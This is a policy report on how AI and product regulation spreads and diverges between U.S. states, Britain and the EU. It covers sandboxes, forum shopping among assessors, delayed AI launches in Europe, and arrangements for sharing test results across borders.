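*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examines how 602 policies spread between states from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states already had it. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party already had it. This held after the researchers accounted for similarities in voters' opinions and migration between states.

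Republican states were slower to join the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, although a larger share of their people would have benefited. The federal government paid the whole cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% later. When Medicaid began in 1966, 37 states joined within two years, and how a state voted did not predict when it joined.

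DellaVigna and Kim could judge effectiveness for only about 50 of the 602 policies. Among these, party politics now plays a significant part in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. This suggests that party loyalty competes with results when states choose policies, though it doesn't prove that states ignore results.

There is also evidence that states learn from each other's failures. *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, from the University of Virginia's Batten School, describes a study of American welfare policies by the political scientist Craig Volden. A state was more likely to drop a policy that had failed in another state, especially one with similar politics. Those states had a clear measure of success, such as the share of welfare recipients who found work, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent.

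Britain has struggled to copy EU rules even when ministers want to. Barnard and colleagues judge that its civil service has the capacity to copy only a tiny share of the relevant product rules.

States have copied or abandoned AI laws before anyone could see their results. New York followed California's law while it was still new. Colorado abandoned its original law, so nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

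### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules or helps a company apply them. It avoids some of the problems above because the regulator can choose what to change and what to measure.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016, for financial technology. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a proposal from Britain's technology department (DSIT), says the FCA's scheme got products to market 40% faster. It projects that companies in a similar scheme for AI would attract 6.6 times more investment than they otherwise would.

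That second figure looks optimistic. In 2020, economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that firms in the FCA's sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms outside it. The FCA also chooses the participants, so some of the gain may come from its selecting promising companies. Neither figure measures customer safety.

DSIT proposed letting ministers suspend specific rules for companies in the AI Growth Lab, with "red lines" around matters such as safety and workers' rights. Successful changes could become permanent. One of its examples is medical imaging, where British law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting each scan. The lab could run an experiment in which AI works alone in a few hospitals, and compare the number of missed tumours with that in other hospitals.

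The lab that ministers launched in June 2026 is more modest. According to the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, it began with legal services and only gives advice, without changing any legal requirements. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* page adds that taking part brings no regulatory approval or protection from enforcement. Such a lab can show where companies find the rules confusing, but not what would happen if the rules were different. Ministers plan to legislate for the stronger version, according to a government answer on the UK Parliament website.

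Other British trials look at how to approve an AI product that keeps changing, a problem for every assessor. The MHRA's "AI Airlock" has studied software that listens to doctors' consultations and writes the notes. One aim is to let developers update their models often without putting patients at risk or filling in too many forms. In November 2026 the agency announced a new trial for AI in mental health. The EU also has to work out how to approve changing products and could use the findings.

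The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, and lists evidence-based learning by regulators among the sandboxes' aims. But according to *MARLA* (2026), the EU has moved the deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin four months later, which leaves little time to improve the rules before they apply.

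*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because regulators and companies learn by working out together what abstract requirements mean in practice. This is plausible for companies in a regulatory sandbox, but those outside face the same uncertainty without a regulator to ask.

Companies volunteer for regulatory sandboxes, and the volunteers are probably more careful than average, so a rule change that is safe in the trial may be less safe when it applies to all companies. Choosing at random which hospitals or scans use the AI would help to separate the AI's effect from differences between the hospitals or scans, but the companies in the trial would still be volunteers.

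### Which AI safety practices have spread?

At least three practices have moved between jurisdictions:

- **Government testing before release.** Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month, and in 2024 the two jointly tested a new Anthropic model before its release. The EU's power to demand access followed in August 2026.
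- **Thresholds based on computing power.** In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU agreed its lower threshold of 10²⁵ that December. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in 2025, but California and New York use the same number.
- **Incident reporting.** The EU's code of practice set deadlines in 2025, and California and New York then wrote their own into law. Burnham now wants an international version.

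These practices spread within months or a few years, though nobody had shown that they reduced harm. No one has shown, for example, that 10²⁶ operations is a better training-compute threshold than 10²⁵. Officials were probably working from the same expert advice and copying whatever text was ready.

Regulators could still learn from the two thresholds. If EU tests found dangerous abilities in models that fall between them, California would have a good reason to lower its threshold without waiting for a disaster. If years of testing found none, the EU would have a reason to raise its own.

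Regulators can learn more easily from a test than from a law because other testers can check the result directly. If one institute finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, another can repeat the test within days, and the developer can fix the fault for users everywhere. Britain is spending another £120 million on its institute, partly to develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its neighbours could use those standards without changing their own laws.

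## Do companies pick the easiest regulator or withhold their AI?

Companies do both. European makers of medical devices could choose among dozens of assessors, some of them lax. Four leading AI developers released about one in nine of their language models late in the EU or not at all. There is little evidence that developers move their laboratories to escape rules, but governments worry about it enough to hold back laws.

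### Stay, split or leave

Suppose a British company sells recruitment software at home and in the EU, where the rules are stricter. It can make a separate version for the EU, sell the strict version everywhere, or leave the EU. The choice depends on four yearly amounts:

- the profit from EU sales, before the cost of the EU's rules
- the cost of complying with those rules
- the extra cost of keeping two versions
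- the profit the company would lose in Britain by selling the strict version there, because that version costs more or does less

If the company stays in the EU, it can either sell one version in both markets and lose some British profit, or pay to keep two versions. It should choose whichever costs less, and stay if its EU profit exceeds that cost plus the cost of complying.

In the table, the company earns £10 million in Britain, compliance costs £2 million, and maintaining two versions costs £1 million. All the figures are invented.

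| EU profit | British profit lost with the strict version | Total with two versions | Total with the strict version everywhere | Total after leaving the EU | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5m | £0.4m | £12m | £12.6m | £10m | Strict version everywhere |
| £5m | £1.5m | £12m | £11.5m | £10m | Two versions |
| £2m | £0.4m | £9m | £9.6m | £10m | Leave |

A company can also leave temporarily, which makes sense if it expects the cost of complying to fall, for example because a regulator is about to explain an unclear law.

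Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this kind of reasoning to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that keeping two versions of a product costs more when a rule affects an early stage of development. A developer can easily show a notice in only one country, but a rule about training data might force it to train two models.

### Does trade pull rules down or up?

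The pessimistic theory is the "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract companies. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1933 that American states had loosened their company law to compete for registrations, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". A company could register in a lenient state and still do business in the others, so strict states lost registration fees without protecting anyone.

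In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, which he called the "California effect". Congress had let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep Californian buyers, and other states later adopted the same limits. German carmakers, which already met American limits on their exports, later supported stricter ones in Europe.

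In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU and named it the "Brussels effect". In her account, the effect requires a large market, regulators able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions.

The two theories mostly concern different kinds of rule. A company can avoid a rule about where it registers or does its research by moving, but it can avoid a rule about what it sells in California only by giving up its Californian customers.

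Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels effect for some high-risk AI, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where companies tend to serve one region, and for many government uses. These forecasts remain untested because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

They also thought that countries with close trade ties to the EU were particularly likely to copy its law. Britain has such ties but has not copied it.

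Data protection provides some early evidence on whether AI companies offer different products in different jurisdictions. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy because ChatGPT broke privacy law, according to *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024). OpenAI blocked the service there for about a month. Before restoring it, the company gave users in every country a setting to keep their chats out of training.

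In August 2024, the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Nearly three months later, xAI added a section for Europe to its privacy policy, as *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) records. Adding text for one region costs almost nothing, so the company had no need to apply it worldwide.

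Tests for dangerous abilities are much harder to split, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world.

### Choosing an assessor under one rulebook

Forum shopping can happen even where the laws are the same. For decades the EU's medical device rules were the same in every member state, and a manufacturer could hire a notified body in any of them.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to inspect it. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's documents and announced its visits in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that many implants were splitting. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

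The PIP case shows that an assessor can miss a fraud, but there is no sign that the company chose TÜV Rheinland for being lenient. In 2012, the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* tested leniency more directly. Their reporters invented a company and a metal hip implant, with a file showing that it had the same kind of faults as hips already recalled. They approached several notified bodies, and one in Slovakia was ready to approve the implant. The investigation did not measure how many real manufacturers shopped around, but a manufacturer with a bad product needed only one willing assessor out of about 80.

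The EU responded by tightening oversight of notified bodies. From 2013, they had to make unannounced visits to manufacturers, and teams from several countries inspected them. Many bodies stopped assessing devices, which left fewer lax ones but contributed to the long queues for certificates.

The AI Act gives makers of biometric software the same choice of any notified body in the EU, except for software for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which a public authority assesses. While so few notified bodies handle AI, makers will have to take whichever has time. Shopping around will become easier as the shortage ends, so the EU will need to watch the assessors most closely then.

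A lax EU assessor can also affect Britain. If Parliament approves the plan to accept CE-marked medical devices indefinitely, devices approved by the EU's most lenient notified body will reach British patients, and the MHRA will have no power to close that body. The EU does not face the same risk from Britain, because it does not recognise British assessors. Refusing recognition is expensive, but it prevents companies from using a neighbour's weakest assessor to enter the market.

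### Data protection cases in Ireland

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies in every member state. Since 2018, a company that operates across the EU has dealt mainly with the regulator in the country of its main EU office. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland, so the regulator of a country with about 1% of the EU's population leads many of the largest cases.

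Most of these companies chose Ireland before the GDPR, for reasons that included low corporate tax, so they probably weren't looking for a lenient privacy regulator, though they may have got one. In December 2020 Ireland's regulator proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board forced it to reconsider. The final fine, in 2021, was €225 million.

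Ireland has since issued most of the largest fines under the GDPR, and when it brought a case against X, the company agreed within days to suspend the disputed training. The WhatsApp case suggests that the other members' power to overrule a lenient regulator matters at least as much as identical rules. British and EU regulators cannot overrule each other.

The EU made the Commission the only enforcer of its rules for general-purpose AI models, so a developer can't get an easier regulator by putting its office in Dublin instead of Paris.

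### AI that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these models, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7%.

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. They relied on public sources and call these judgements tentative. Companies would rather blame a regulator than admit that a product was not ready, so regulation may be the main cause of fewer than 56 cases.

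Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Britain and the EU had broadly similar data protection laws during this period, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this was because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

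Fortune (2025) described the late launches as an "innovation gap" for Europe. The table shows when four of the best known products arrived:

| Product | United States | Britain | EU | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 | Regulators questioned training on users' posts |
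| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed EU competition rules |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | OpenAI cited regulation in general |

All four reached the EU within 18 months, so the companies had only postponed the launches. Delays have also become rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

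The delays seldom affected the best models. Britain has never had to wait for the model that ranked highest across a broad set of benchmarks. The EU has waited once, for 71 days, before Anthropic let Europeans use Claude 3 Opus on its website, though European developers could build on the model from the first day.

The largest dispute of 2026 concerned Apple's new assistant, Siri AI. The Digital Markets Act requires the biggest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. In June Apple said the Act would force it to let other companies' assistants reach users' data without proper protection, so it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. The Commission replied that the decision was "Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Apple said it had designed a solution to introduce over 18 months, but the Commission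 said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption.

Apple and the Commission had not settled the matter by mid-August, when the Commission published its own account, as Lefebvre (2026) reported in *Siri AI en Europe*. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on its Mac computers, according to its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*. The Digital Markets Act's platform duties cover the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, which supports Apple's claim that the Act was the reason for the delay. Apple may still have been able to find a design that complied. The dispute was about competition and privacy, not the AI Act.

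Fritz and Giardini cite earlier delays by Meta and Apple as evidence that differences between national rules lead companies to abandon whole markets. But both companies were reacting to the EU's own rules, which would have cost them as much if every other country had adopted them. Divergence did make waiting less costly, because the companies could launch in the United States or Britain in the meantime.

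### Do developers move their laboratories?

Rules on sales give a developer little reason to move. The AI Act covers a model sold in the EU whether the developer trained it in Paris or San Francisco. Moving lets a developer avoid only rules on development, such as limits on training data or dangerous experiments.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened an office in Dublin.

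Critics of EU regulation also cite start-ups that left. *歐盟監管枷鎖拖累AI發展* (何, 2026) reports a Center for Data Innovation estimate that about 30% of the EU's most promising young companies have left, with regulation a main reason. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness gives a similar figure, finding that close to 30% of the European start-ups that came to be worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. If the two figures have the same origin, the AI Act cannot have caused the departures, because it became law in 2024. Most of the companies in Draghi's figure went to the United States, where it is easier to raise money. Moving their headquarters would not exempt them from EU rules on what they sell in Europe.

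A race to the bottom can start even if no company moves, because a government may hold back a rule for fear that companies will leave. In 2026 British technology ministers resisted closer alignment with EU AI rules partly because they thought lighter regulation had attracted investment, according to City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*. The article relies on unnamed sources, who gave no example of a company that would leave.

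### Would a British law cost access to the best models?

Jonathan Reynolds warned on the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. He was opposing a legal duty to have the most powerful models independently tested before release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he also argued that a British law could achieve little while the United States and China dominate development.

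The Labour MP Liam Byrne, whose committee had called for new powers over AI, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since Britain already sets terms for cars and medicines. Reynolds's question is whether AI developers would accept them.

A developer would leave only if British rules cost it more than it earns in Britain. Leading developers earn a lot there. In 2025 OpenAI and the government described Britain as one of OpenAI's three largest markets for paying subscribers. The rules could add little cost, because several developers already let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release.

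A slow test would be more of a problem. Suppose testing takes four weeks after a model is ready and the developer replaces the model every four months. British customers would then have the newest model only three-quarters of the time and the previous one for the rest. That is a disadvantage, especially for companies that compete with American rivals, but a much smaller one than losing access. If the institute tested the model while the developer was still doing its own checks, there might be no delay.

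Experience with data protection law suggests that Reynolds is partly right. The law is binding, and it delayed some products in Britain. The worst delays came from unclear rules about training data, and a testing duty with a fixed deadline would be easier to plan for.

Britain has also lost access to models without passing a law. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company switched them off worldwide (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The government had lifted the controls by 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). GovAI now thinks American security policy may restrict European access more than European regulation does. This weakens Reynolds's case that avoiding regulation protects access, unless a British law would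 itself provoke the US government.

Constantin reports a stronger worry among Reynolds's colleagues, that a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American models. The institute sees these models before release only because developers agree, and a law on AI sold in Britain would not automatically cover a model not yet offered for sale. Parliament could require a test before release as a condition of later sale. But it would be hard to force a company in California to share a model that it planned to use only internally, and a developer that resented the law might stop sharing its models voluntarily.

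### What withheld products do to safety

Withholding a product protects people when the product would mainly harm its own users. Italy's month without ChatGPT led to better privacy settings. A late launch can also let other countries find the faults first, as may have happened with the medical devices in Hwang and colleagues' study. A developer can often correct a hosted AI model for everyone at once, so the countries that waited receive the corrected version.

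So far these benefits have been mostly accidental, because companies did not choose which products to delay according to how dangerous they were. Those in GovAI's data held models back mainly over uncertainty about personal data, and Apple's dispute was about competition.

Withholding a model from a country does much less to prevent one person from harming another. If a British hospital could not use the best model to find weaknesses in its computers, a criminal abroad could still use that model to attack it. The country with the stricter rule could then become less safe, while the risk elsewhere stayed the same. Attackers may soon have strong tools. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI systems had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours.

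That is a reason to let defenders use a dangerous model early, and developers have begun to do so. GovAI lists several models that companies released in 2026 only to selected organisations. A British or EU rule that delayed every use of a model, including use by defenders, could do more harm than one that covered only general release.

### Models that anyone can download

National rules are weakest against open models, which anyone can download and run. Once copies exist on thousands of computers, regulators can't recall them and developers can't fix them all. A user with modest skill can also remove many of the safeguards.

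Meta's release of new Llama models in September 2024 shows how little a company can withhold in this way. The models could interpret images, and their licence gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU. But the licence still let Europeans use products that others had built with the models, and it depended on people obeying it, since copies were soon available from other websites.

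Italy had a similar experience with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 its regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the company's main model, and Microsoft was already offering it on its own servers. The order protected privacy, because a copy that runs on an Italian computer sends no data to China, but it would not have stopped anyone from using the model to write malicious software.

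A government can regulate an employer that uses an open model to reject job applicants, or a cloud company that rents the model to customers, but it has no comparable control over a criminal who runs a copy at home. If any country allows the release of an open model that can help with serious attacks, its neighbours face the same danger whatever their own laws require.

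## How can neighbours keep different rules without approving everything twice?

The most promising way is to accept each other's test results and still decide separately. A second regulator can then refuse a product that its neighbour approved, without making the manufacturer pay for the same tests again. This is a form of reliance, one of five arrangements that governments use:

| Arrangement | What a government gives up | Who decides whether a product is safe | Example |
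|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral recognition | Its own check before sale, with nothing in return | The neighbour | Britain accepts the CE mark |
| Reliance with power to refuse | Some of its own detailed review | Both | Britain's route for medicines approved abroad |
| Mutual recognition of assessors | Control over who does the testing | An assessor on either side, using the rules of the market where the product will be sold | EU agreements with Japan and Australia |
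| Dynamic alignment | The right to set its own rules | Either side, under one set of rules | Draft EU-UK food agreement |
| Shared minimum | The right to go below the minimum | Each for itself | Much EU employment law |

### Accepting approvals from abroad

By unilaterally recognising EU product assessments, Britain kept EU goods in its shops but weakened its bargaining position. EU manufacturers already need only one assessment to sell in both markets. UK in Changing Europe's *UK EU Divergence Tracker Q1 2026* (2026) suggests that the EU therefore has little to gain from a treaty that would give British manufacturers the same advantage.

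In finance, Britain and the EU can each declare the other's rules "equivalent" to their own. Barnard and colleagues count 21 British decisions in favour of the European Economic Area and only two EU decisions in favour of Britain. The EU can also revoke its decisions, so a firm that relies on one could lose market access.

Under reliance, a regulator draws on a foreign approval but makes the final decision itself. The UK's MHRA has had such a route for medicines approved abroad since January 2024. It aims to decide within 60 days, or 110 for harder cases, and can still refuse. How much this protects patients depends on whether its reviewers have time to disagree with the foreign regulator. If they never refuse anything, the result is much the same as unilateral recognition.

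HSE wants to use reliance for chemicals. Under draft regulations from February 2026, it would no longer have to consider every hazard opinion from the EU's chemicals agency, and could copy EU decisions through a fast track. UK in a Changing Europe points out that the draft contains no duty to keep up with the EU, and that Parliament would have little say over what HSE chose to copy. Britain has matched few EU restrictions since Brexit, so a faster procedure may not be enough for it to keep up.

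### Why the EU rejected Britain's proposal

Under a mutual recognition agreement, the two sides can keep different rules. A laboratory in Birmingham could test a machine against EU rules for sale in France and against British rules for sale at home. The machine would still need both marks, but the same laboratory could do both assessments.

Britain proposed such an agreement before its summit with the EU in May 2025, and the European Commission rejected it. Reland (2026), in *Alignment on goods, is the feeling mutual?*, gives two likely reasons. The agreement would have made British manufacturers more competitive without an obvious benefit to the EU, and it would have taken work from EU assessors.

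In April 2026, however, EU governments authorised talks on a similar agreement with South Korea. Reland explains that the EU wants Korea's advanced goods so that it can depend less on China, and that Korea is too far away for many EU manufacturers to have their products tested there. Britain is close enough for its assessors to compete for that work, which makes an agreement valuable to Britain but a threat to EU assessors.

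There is also a safety objection. A British assessor could approve products for the whole EU, and EU authorities would depend on Britain to supervise it. The PIP breast implant scandal showed how much harm one poorly supervised assessor can allow, even inside the EU. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting each side inspect the other's assessors and suspend them.

Some EU manufacturers want an agreement. Orgalim (2025), which represents Europe's technology industries, argued that British assessors would add capacity, shorten waiting times and lower prices. This argument may be stronger for AI, because the EU has few notified bodies to assess it. The AI Act lets assessors from outside the EU act as notified bodies if their country has a suitable agreement with the EU. But Britain has no AI approvals to offer in return, and few British assessors have experience of testing AI against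 a law like the EU's.

Makers assess some AI products themselves, such as recruitment software, so neighbours have no outside assessor to recognise. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) noted that Britain and the EU already accept makers' own declarations for the types of product for which they accepted them when their trade agreement took effect.

### The worry about cherry-picking

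EU officials describe attempts to get the benefits of the single market without its obligations, such as free movement of workers, as "cherry-picking". This worry grew more prominent in May 2026, when Britain suggested a single market for goods with the EU, a much larger step than recognising test bodies. According to Alliance News' *European Union spurns UK push to create single market for goods* (2026), one concern was that Britain could get a better deal than the member states. Dawn's *UK floated single market for goods with EU* (2026) reports that the EU suggested a customs union or closer ties through the European Economic Area instead.

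Reland expects the same objection if Britain asks for an arrangement like Switzerland's. The Swiss follow most EU product rules, and the two sides accept each other's assessments for about two-thirds of their industrial trade by value. Even so, Swiss medical devices lost that recognition in 2021. IPPR estimated that recognition would add billions of pounds to British exports. It still concludes that the EU would find an agreement most acceptable if Britain also promised dynamic alignment.

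### India's test bodies

Britain and India chose a looser arrangement, which took effect with their trade agreement on 15 July 2026. An Indian assessor can apply to certify certain goods for Great Britain, but British authorities must accredit and approve the assessor first. According to the British government's guidance, *National treatment of conformity assessment bodies (NTCABs) with India* (2026), British assessors apply directly to India's accreditation bodies, which must treat them like Indian applicants. If India refuses a British assessor without good reason, the British government can question the decision.

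A British manufacturer whose assessor has Indian accreditation no longer has to send its goods to India for testing. Each government still chooses which assessors to trust, so neither has to rely on the other's accreditor. But supervision is harder because British officials have to judge the work of laboratories thousands of miles away. They can withdraw an approval, but would probably need India's help to investigate a fraud.

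Northern Ireland is outside the arrangement, because it follows EU rules on goods and the EU has no similar agreement with India.

Under the Indian model, an EU accreditor could check each British laboratory itself, which would address one of the EU's possible objections to recognising British assessors. The commercial objection would remain, because approved British laboratories would still take work from EU ones.

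### Following the EU's food rules

Dynamic alignment ends double approval by keeping the two sets of rules identical. Britain and the EU announced an agreement of this kind on food, animals and plants at their summit on 20 November 2026, and published the draft six days later. Barnard and colleagues describe the usual method, in which an annex lists the EU laws that apply. When the EU changes its rules in that area, the annex changes and Britain must follow.

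In return, British exporters will no longer need costly health certificates for products such as meat, according to Edwicker's *FAQ* (2026), published by the pro-European campaign group Best for Britain. The head of food at M&S complained that sending the company's spaghetti bolognese to Dublin currently takes "a vet's signature and even the Latin name of a cow". The British government projects a gain of up to £5.1 billion a year.

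Britain pays for this with its say over the rules. Fella (2026), in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*, a briefing for MPs, sets out the terms:

- Britain can comment on EU proposals while officials are preparing them, but it has no vote.
- If Britain refuses to adopt a new EU law, the EU can take "appropriate temporary measures".
- Independent arbitrators settle disputes, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets any EU law involved.
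- A side that leaves in the first ten years must usually pay the other's costs of rebuilding border checks.

Some people in farming have called the deal a "win win", but Clarke (2026) is warier in *Dynamic alignment with EU rulebook is fraught with danger*, published in *Farmers Weekly*.

The agreement is still a draft. Both sides must sign and ratify it, along with agreements on carbon trading and young people's right to live abroad, because none of the three can fully take effect without the others. Food exporters will have to wait until March 2028, according to Harvey (2026), in *UK-EU SPS agreement*.

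The agreement could make people in Britain safer where the EU is stricter. The European Commission's *Draft Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* covers pesticides, so Britain would probably have to ban the ingredients that only the EU has banned so far, unless an exception applies. But Britain would lose its independent judgement, so if the EU wrongly decided a food additive was safe, Britain would normally have to allow it too.

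Dynamic alignment would have had mixed results for AI. If Britain had promised to follow the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models would now have legal duties there. But it would also have had to postpone its rules on high-risk systems when the EU did in July 2026, without having a vote on the delay.

### Going further than a shared minimum

A shared minimum lets each government add its own protections. EU employment law often works this way. Barnard and colleagues note that Britain's new law on workers' rights goes beyond EU rules on mass redundancies.

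Different rules cause difficulty when goods cross the border. Britain has proposed moving laying hens out of the larger "colony" cages that the EU still allows. UK in a Changing Europe expects that Britain will probably have to keep accepting animal products from countries with lower welfare standards. British egg producers could then pay for better conditions while cheaper imports undercut them. Britain could protect them by refusing the imports, but foreign producers would then have to prove they met the British rule as well as their own.

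A British AI rule stricter than an international minimum would have to cover American models too. Exempting imports would defeat its purpose, because foreign companies make nearly all the leading models. British officials could limit the extra work by testing only for the additional requirement and accepting foreign evidence for the rest.

### Sharing tests but deciding separately

Chemicals regulators already share test results in this way. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's safety tests on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules. Each government still decides whether to restrict the chemical.

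A regulator that accepts a neighbour's test data also needs access to it. When Britain left the EU's chemicals system, firms had to buy the right to resubmit their tests. An agreement to share test data therefore needs to settle who can use the data and at what price.

Medicines regulators accept some of each other's evidence but not all. Barnard and colleagues explain that Britain and the EU accept each other's inspections of medicine suppliers. Britain also accepts the EU's tests of individual batches, but the EU does not accept Britain's, although it accepts tests from the United States and Australia.

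The table extends the earlier example, in which companies try to sell 100 dangerous products and the first regulator misses 20. The tests failed to reveal the fault in 10 of those, and reviewers misread the results for the other 10. A second regulator also blocks everything the first one rejects, and reading a file takes it 15% as much work as a full assessment.

| What the second regulator does | Extra work, compared with a full assessment | Dangerous products that reach its market |
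|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first approval | None | 20 |
| Reads the same test data and decides for itself | 15% | 11 |
| Reads every file, but fully reassesses the riskiest fifth | 32% | 8 |
| Repeats everything | 100% | 4 |

The third row assumes that the riskiest fifth contains half of the dangerous products. The numbers are invented, but they show why a full repeat is rarely the best use of scarce assessors. Reading the same data gives more than half of the benefit for about a seventh of the work. Repeating some tests is still worthwhile, because rereading the data cannot reveal a fault that the original tests missed.

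### Who is sharing AI tests?

The national AI institutes have begun to compare their methods. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of a Llama model from Meta, partly to learn how to make tests by different teams comparable. The table shows the main plans for wider cooperation that involve Britain:

| Plan | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
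|---|---|---|
| UK-Canada AI security partnership | Information on risks, testing methods and technical standards | Renewed in October 2026; coordinated tests are only under discussion |
| UK-EU Digital Partnership | AI, cybersecurity, online safety and digital wallets | Planned for early 2027 |
| AI assurance partnership between Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office | Cooperation on checking AI | Proposed by techUK, a lobby group |
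| Council of Europe convention on AI | Human rights principles and a duty to manage risks | Signed by Britain and the EU; binding on each only after ratification |
| Manchester Compact | Burnham's four guardrails | A British aim for its G20 presidency in 2027 |

The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes the Canadian partnership in detail. Shepherd (2026) reported in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that industry groups welcomed the planned partnership with the EU.

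TechUK made its proposal in September and also called for mutual recognition agreements, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026). A partnership between the two AI bodies would make sense because it would combine the EU's legal right to inspect models with the British institute's larger team of testers.

Developers might object, because the EU can fine them for what the tests reveal. If the British institute passed its results directly to the EU, some developers might stop showing it their unreleased models. The two bodies could start by sharing test methods and results on models already on sale, which would put that access at less risk.

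The Council of Europe convention sets a shared minimum and lets its members give people more protection. It does not create certificates that other countries must accept, so it would not by itself remove any double testing.

### What AI evidence could cross a border?

Results from automated tests of dangerous abilities transfer well between regulators if the second regulator knows exactly which version of the model the first one tested, with which settings, and can read the model's answers. The second regulator can also rerun a sample of the tests cheaply, which is much harder with a crash test or a clinical trial.

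When experts try to get around a model's safeguards, their successes are more useful to regulators in other jurisdictions than their failures. If British testers get a model to help with a cyberattack, the EU can treat that as proof of a weakness. The EU learns much less from a failed attempt, because another team might succeed.

Audits of a company's procedures can serve two regulators if both use the same standard. Tests of how AI performs on people are harder to reuse. An AI tool that finds tumours accurately in German patients' scans may do worse in a British hospital with different scanners and patients. The British regulator would need the detailed results of the German tests, and perhaps a small local trial.

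Each regulator would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Britain and the EU could agree that a model completes a certain hacking task half the time but disagree about whether to restrict it. Each regulator would also have to check that the tested version is the one on sale.

Burnham's Manchester Compact could help most by setting common test methods. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The Compact may stay general, because G20 agreements are not legally binding and need the support of countries as different as the United States and China. But governments could use the same test methods even if they disagreed about the law.

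Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Governments without their own testers would gain checks they could not otherwise carry out. But if they all relied on the British institute, a danger its tests missed could go unnoticed in all those countries.
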